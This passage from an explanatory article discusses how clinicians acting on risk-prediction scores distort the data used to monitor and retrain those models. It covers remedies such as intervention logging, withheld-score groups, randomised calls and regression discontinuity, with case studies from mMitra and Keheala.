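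The team also tried retraining the model after every ten patients, using separate patients for monitoring. The model's AUC rose from 0.59 early in the pandemic to 0.63, and the monitoring raised no alarm. But the test replayed old records, and the doctors had never seen the model's scores. It therefore shows that the method can detect a change, but not that it works when doctors respond to the model's warnings.

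The paper's simulations include such doctors. When the doctors treated nearly everyone with a score above 50%, and the model had deteriorated mostly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later because few of those patients were left to monitor.

Feng and colleagues assume that the records clearly separate treated from untreated patients. When help goes unlogged, treated patients are counted in the standard-care group. Suppose 60 patients with a predicted risk of 30% have no recorded treatment, but a nurse's phone call has halved the risk for 30 of them. The monitor compares 18 expected events with about 13 or 14 observed events, so a correct model appears to overestimate risk.

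If the nurse had always made these calls at the same rate, the second condition might still hold. Calls prompted by the model won't meet it, because they start when the model does and may become more common as staff learn to trust it. They can also hide a real failure. If untreated risk rises from 30% to 36% while staff begin calling a third of these patients, the recorded rate stays at 30% and doesn't trigger an alarm.

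### A button next to the score

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to have staff record the help they give on the same screen that shows the risk score. A worker could tap "reached by phone", "no answer", "visited" or "no contact", and the software could add the time and the displayed score. Without the "no contact" button, a blank could mean either that nobody contacted the patient or that nobody recorded the contact. A second tap could record the reason for the call, such as "lives alone", which would help capture the hidden knowledge described earlier.

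This takes a few seconds per patient, but setting it up may be disruptive. Vaid and colleagues think hospitals would have to stop using their current models until they could record whether doctors act on predictions. Some workers will skip the buttons on busy days, so the programme should phone a random sample of patients to check the log.

If staff call every patient who scores at least 20%, even a perfect log of the calls can't show what those patients' risk would have been without a call. To measure that risk, developers have to withhold either the score or the call from some patients.

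### Withholding some scores

One arrangement is a withheld-score group, a randomly chosen set of patients whose scores the software calculates but hides from staff. Staff treat these patients as they would without the model, and developers use only these patients' outcomes to test and retrain the model. Liley and colleagues call this kind of group a hold-out set and list it as one of three types of solution, along with more complex modelling and controlled interventions.

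This breaks the feedback loop but leaves the older bias. Workers who already visited patients in trouble will keep visiting them, so the group's outcomes reflect the risk under usual care, not the untreated risk.

How many patients the group needs depends on the question. Suppose a programme has 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom score 30%. Suppose also that calls halve their risk and that staff would call none of them without the score.

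| High-scoring patients whose scores are hidden | Margin of error for their risk | Extra hospital stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | ±13 points | 7–8 |
| 100 | ±9 points | 15 |
| 320 | ±5 points | 48 |

Hiding the scores of a hundred patients is enough to tell a 30% risk from a 15% one, which keeps the analyst from wrongly halving the scores. Halving them would cause about 150 extra hospital stays in the following year, ten times as many as hiding the scores of this group. Retraining the whole model requires a much larger group, because it must include enough patients of every kind. The programme can limit the harm by hiding scores only in the months before an update and choosing different patients each time.

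Hiding scores for randomly chosen patients works less well once staff learn what the model flags. A nurse who sees that it flags everyone with three missed doses will soon start calling such patients whether or not she sees a score. Hiding scores from whole clinics avoids this problem, but patients in the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so the programme needs more patients for the same precision.

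The ethical objection to withholding the score is that staff who could help a patient aren't told she may be in danger. Cooper and colleagues rejected a random trial in pneumonia for a similar reason. One reply is that nobody had the score before the model was introduced, and nobody knows whether showing it helps until it is tested. Patients also keep their usual care, and staff can still act on their own judgement.

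These replies are weaker once a trial has shown that the scores save lives. The programme can then argue that hiding some scores protects future patients from a faulty update, but the patients whose scores are hidden bear a risk for the benefit of others. Hiding scores therefore needs independent oversight and a clear limit on the number of patients affected. Showing staff every score above, say, 60% would protect the patients in most danger, but the programme would learn nothing new about them.

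If a programme can call only 500 of its 1,000 high-scoring patients, 500 will go without a call however the programme chooses them. Choosing them at random then does far less harm than it would if the programme could call everyone, and perhaps none if nobody knows who would benefit most.

### Drawing lots for the calls

In that situation, the programme can randomise the calls. If it calls 500 of the 1,000 patients, chosen by lot, about 75 of them will go into hospital, compared with about 150 of the 500 it doesn't call. That gives a treated risk of 15% and an untreated risk of 30%, so the benefit is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

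The lottery also guards against poor logging, because the software has a record of whom it chose even if a worker forgets to record the call. If workers fail to reach some of the chosen patients, or call some of the others anyway, the comparison still gives the effect of being on the list, although that will be smaller than the effect of a call. Any other unrecorded help, such as a daughter's reminders, should be about equally common in both groups, so the 30% is the risk without a call but with such help continuing.

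A programme could also use unequal chances, for example giving the highest-scoring patients a 90% chance of a call and others a 30% chance, and then weight the results as in the earlier examples. Because it set the chances itself, it doesn't have to guess why staff chose one patient over another.

### Comparing patients on either side of the cut-off

A programme that won't randomise can still estimate the effect of its calls by comparing patients just below and just above its threshold. Patients who score 19% and 21% are nearly alike, but only those who score 21% get calls. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It is a planned version of the search for jumps in risk curves described earlier.

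Staff rarely follow a threshold exactly. Suppose they call 10% of patients just below the threshold and 70% of those just above it, and that a call lowers a patient's risk from 20% to 10%.

| | Share called | Went into hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just below the cut-off | 10% | 19% |
| Just above the cut-off | 70% | 13% |

Hospital stays drop by 6 points as the share of patients called rises by 60 points, so each call lowers risk by 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 points. If nobody logged the calls, the analyst could still tell from the 6-point drop that crossing the threshold changes what happens to patients. She would know not to retrain on the records as they stand, but she couldn't calculate the effect of a call.

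The comparison fails if something else starts at the same score, such as a letter to the family doctor, or if staff can adjust the inputs to move a patient above the cut-off. It needs several hundred patients on each side of the cut-off to detect an effect of this size. The result applies only to patients near the cut-off, and calls may work differently for someone with a 60% risk.

### Planned calls to mothers in India

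The maternal-health programme mMitra shows what an organisation can learn by planning its phone calls as an experiment. Through mMitra, the Mumbai non-profit ARMMAN sends new and expectant mothers free automated voice messages about pregnancy and infant care. Many women stop listening. Staff can phone some of them to encourage them to start listening again, but like the city's tuberculosis workers, they don't have time to phone everyone.

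In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), Mate, Madaan and colleagues tested an algorithm for choosing which women to phone. It estimated each woman's chance of listening in the coming week with and without a call. There were too few past calls to estimate these chances separately for each woman, so the researchers pooled data from women with similar listening habits. The algorithm then chose the women whom a call now would help most, taking later weeks into account.

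This can produce a very different list from a ranking by risk. For example, one woman might have a 20% chance of listening without a call and 25% with one, while another has a 50% chance without a call and 80% with one. The first is at higher risk of dropping out, but a call raises the second woman's chance of listening by six times as much.

The trial covered 23,003 women over seven weeks. One group had calls that the algorithm chose, another had calls in a fixed order, and a third had no scheduled calls. The first group had about 30% fewer drops in engagement than the other groups. The trial measured whether women kept listening, so it can't show whether the calls improved the women's or their babies' health.

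The records are as useful to a developer as the result. The phone system logs whether each woman listened, the call lists show which women staff meant to call, and the third group shows what happens without scheduled calls. The tuberculosis data from the same city had no equivalent of the call lists or the third group.

Keheala, a service in Kenya, asks tuberculosis patients to confirm every dose by phone. Supporters' contact with patients wasn't randomised, but its timing varied for administrative reasons. *Improving Tuberculosis Treatment Adherence Support* used Keheala's records of this contact to estimate that a personal message raised the odds of confirming a dose the next day by 35%. As with 99DOTS, a confirmation doesn't prove that the patient took the pill. The estimate also depends on the timing being unrelated to how patients were doing. If supporters had first contacted the patients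 they were most worried about, the true effect would probably be larger.
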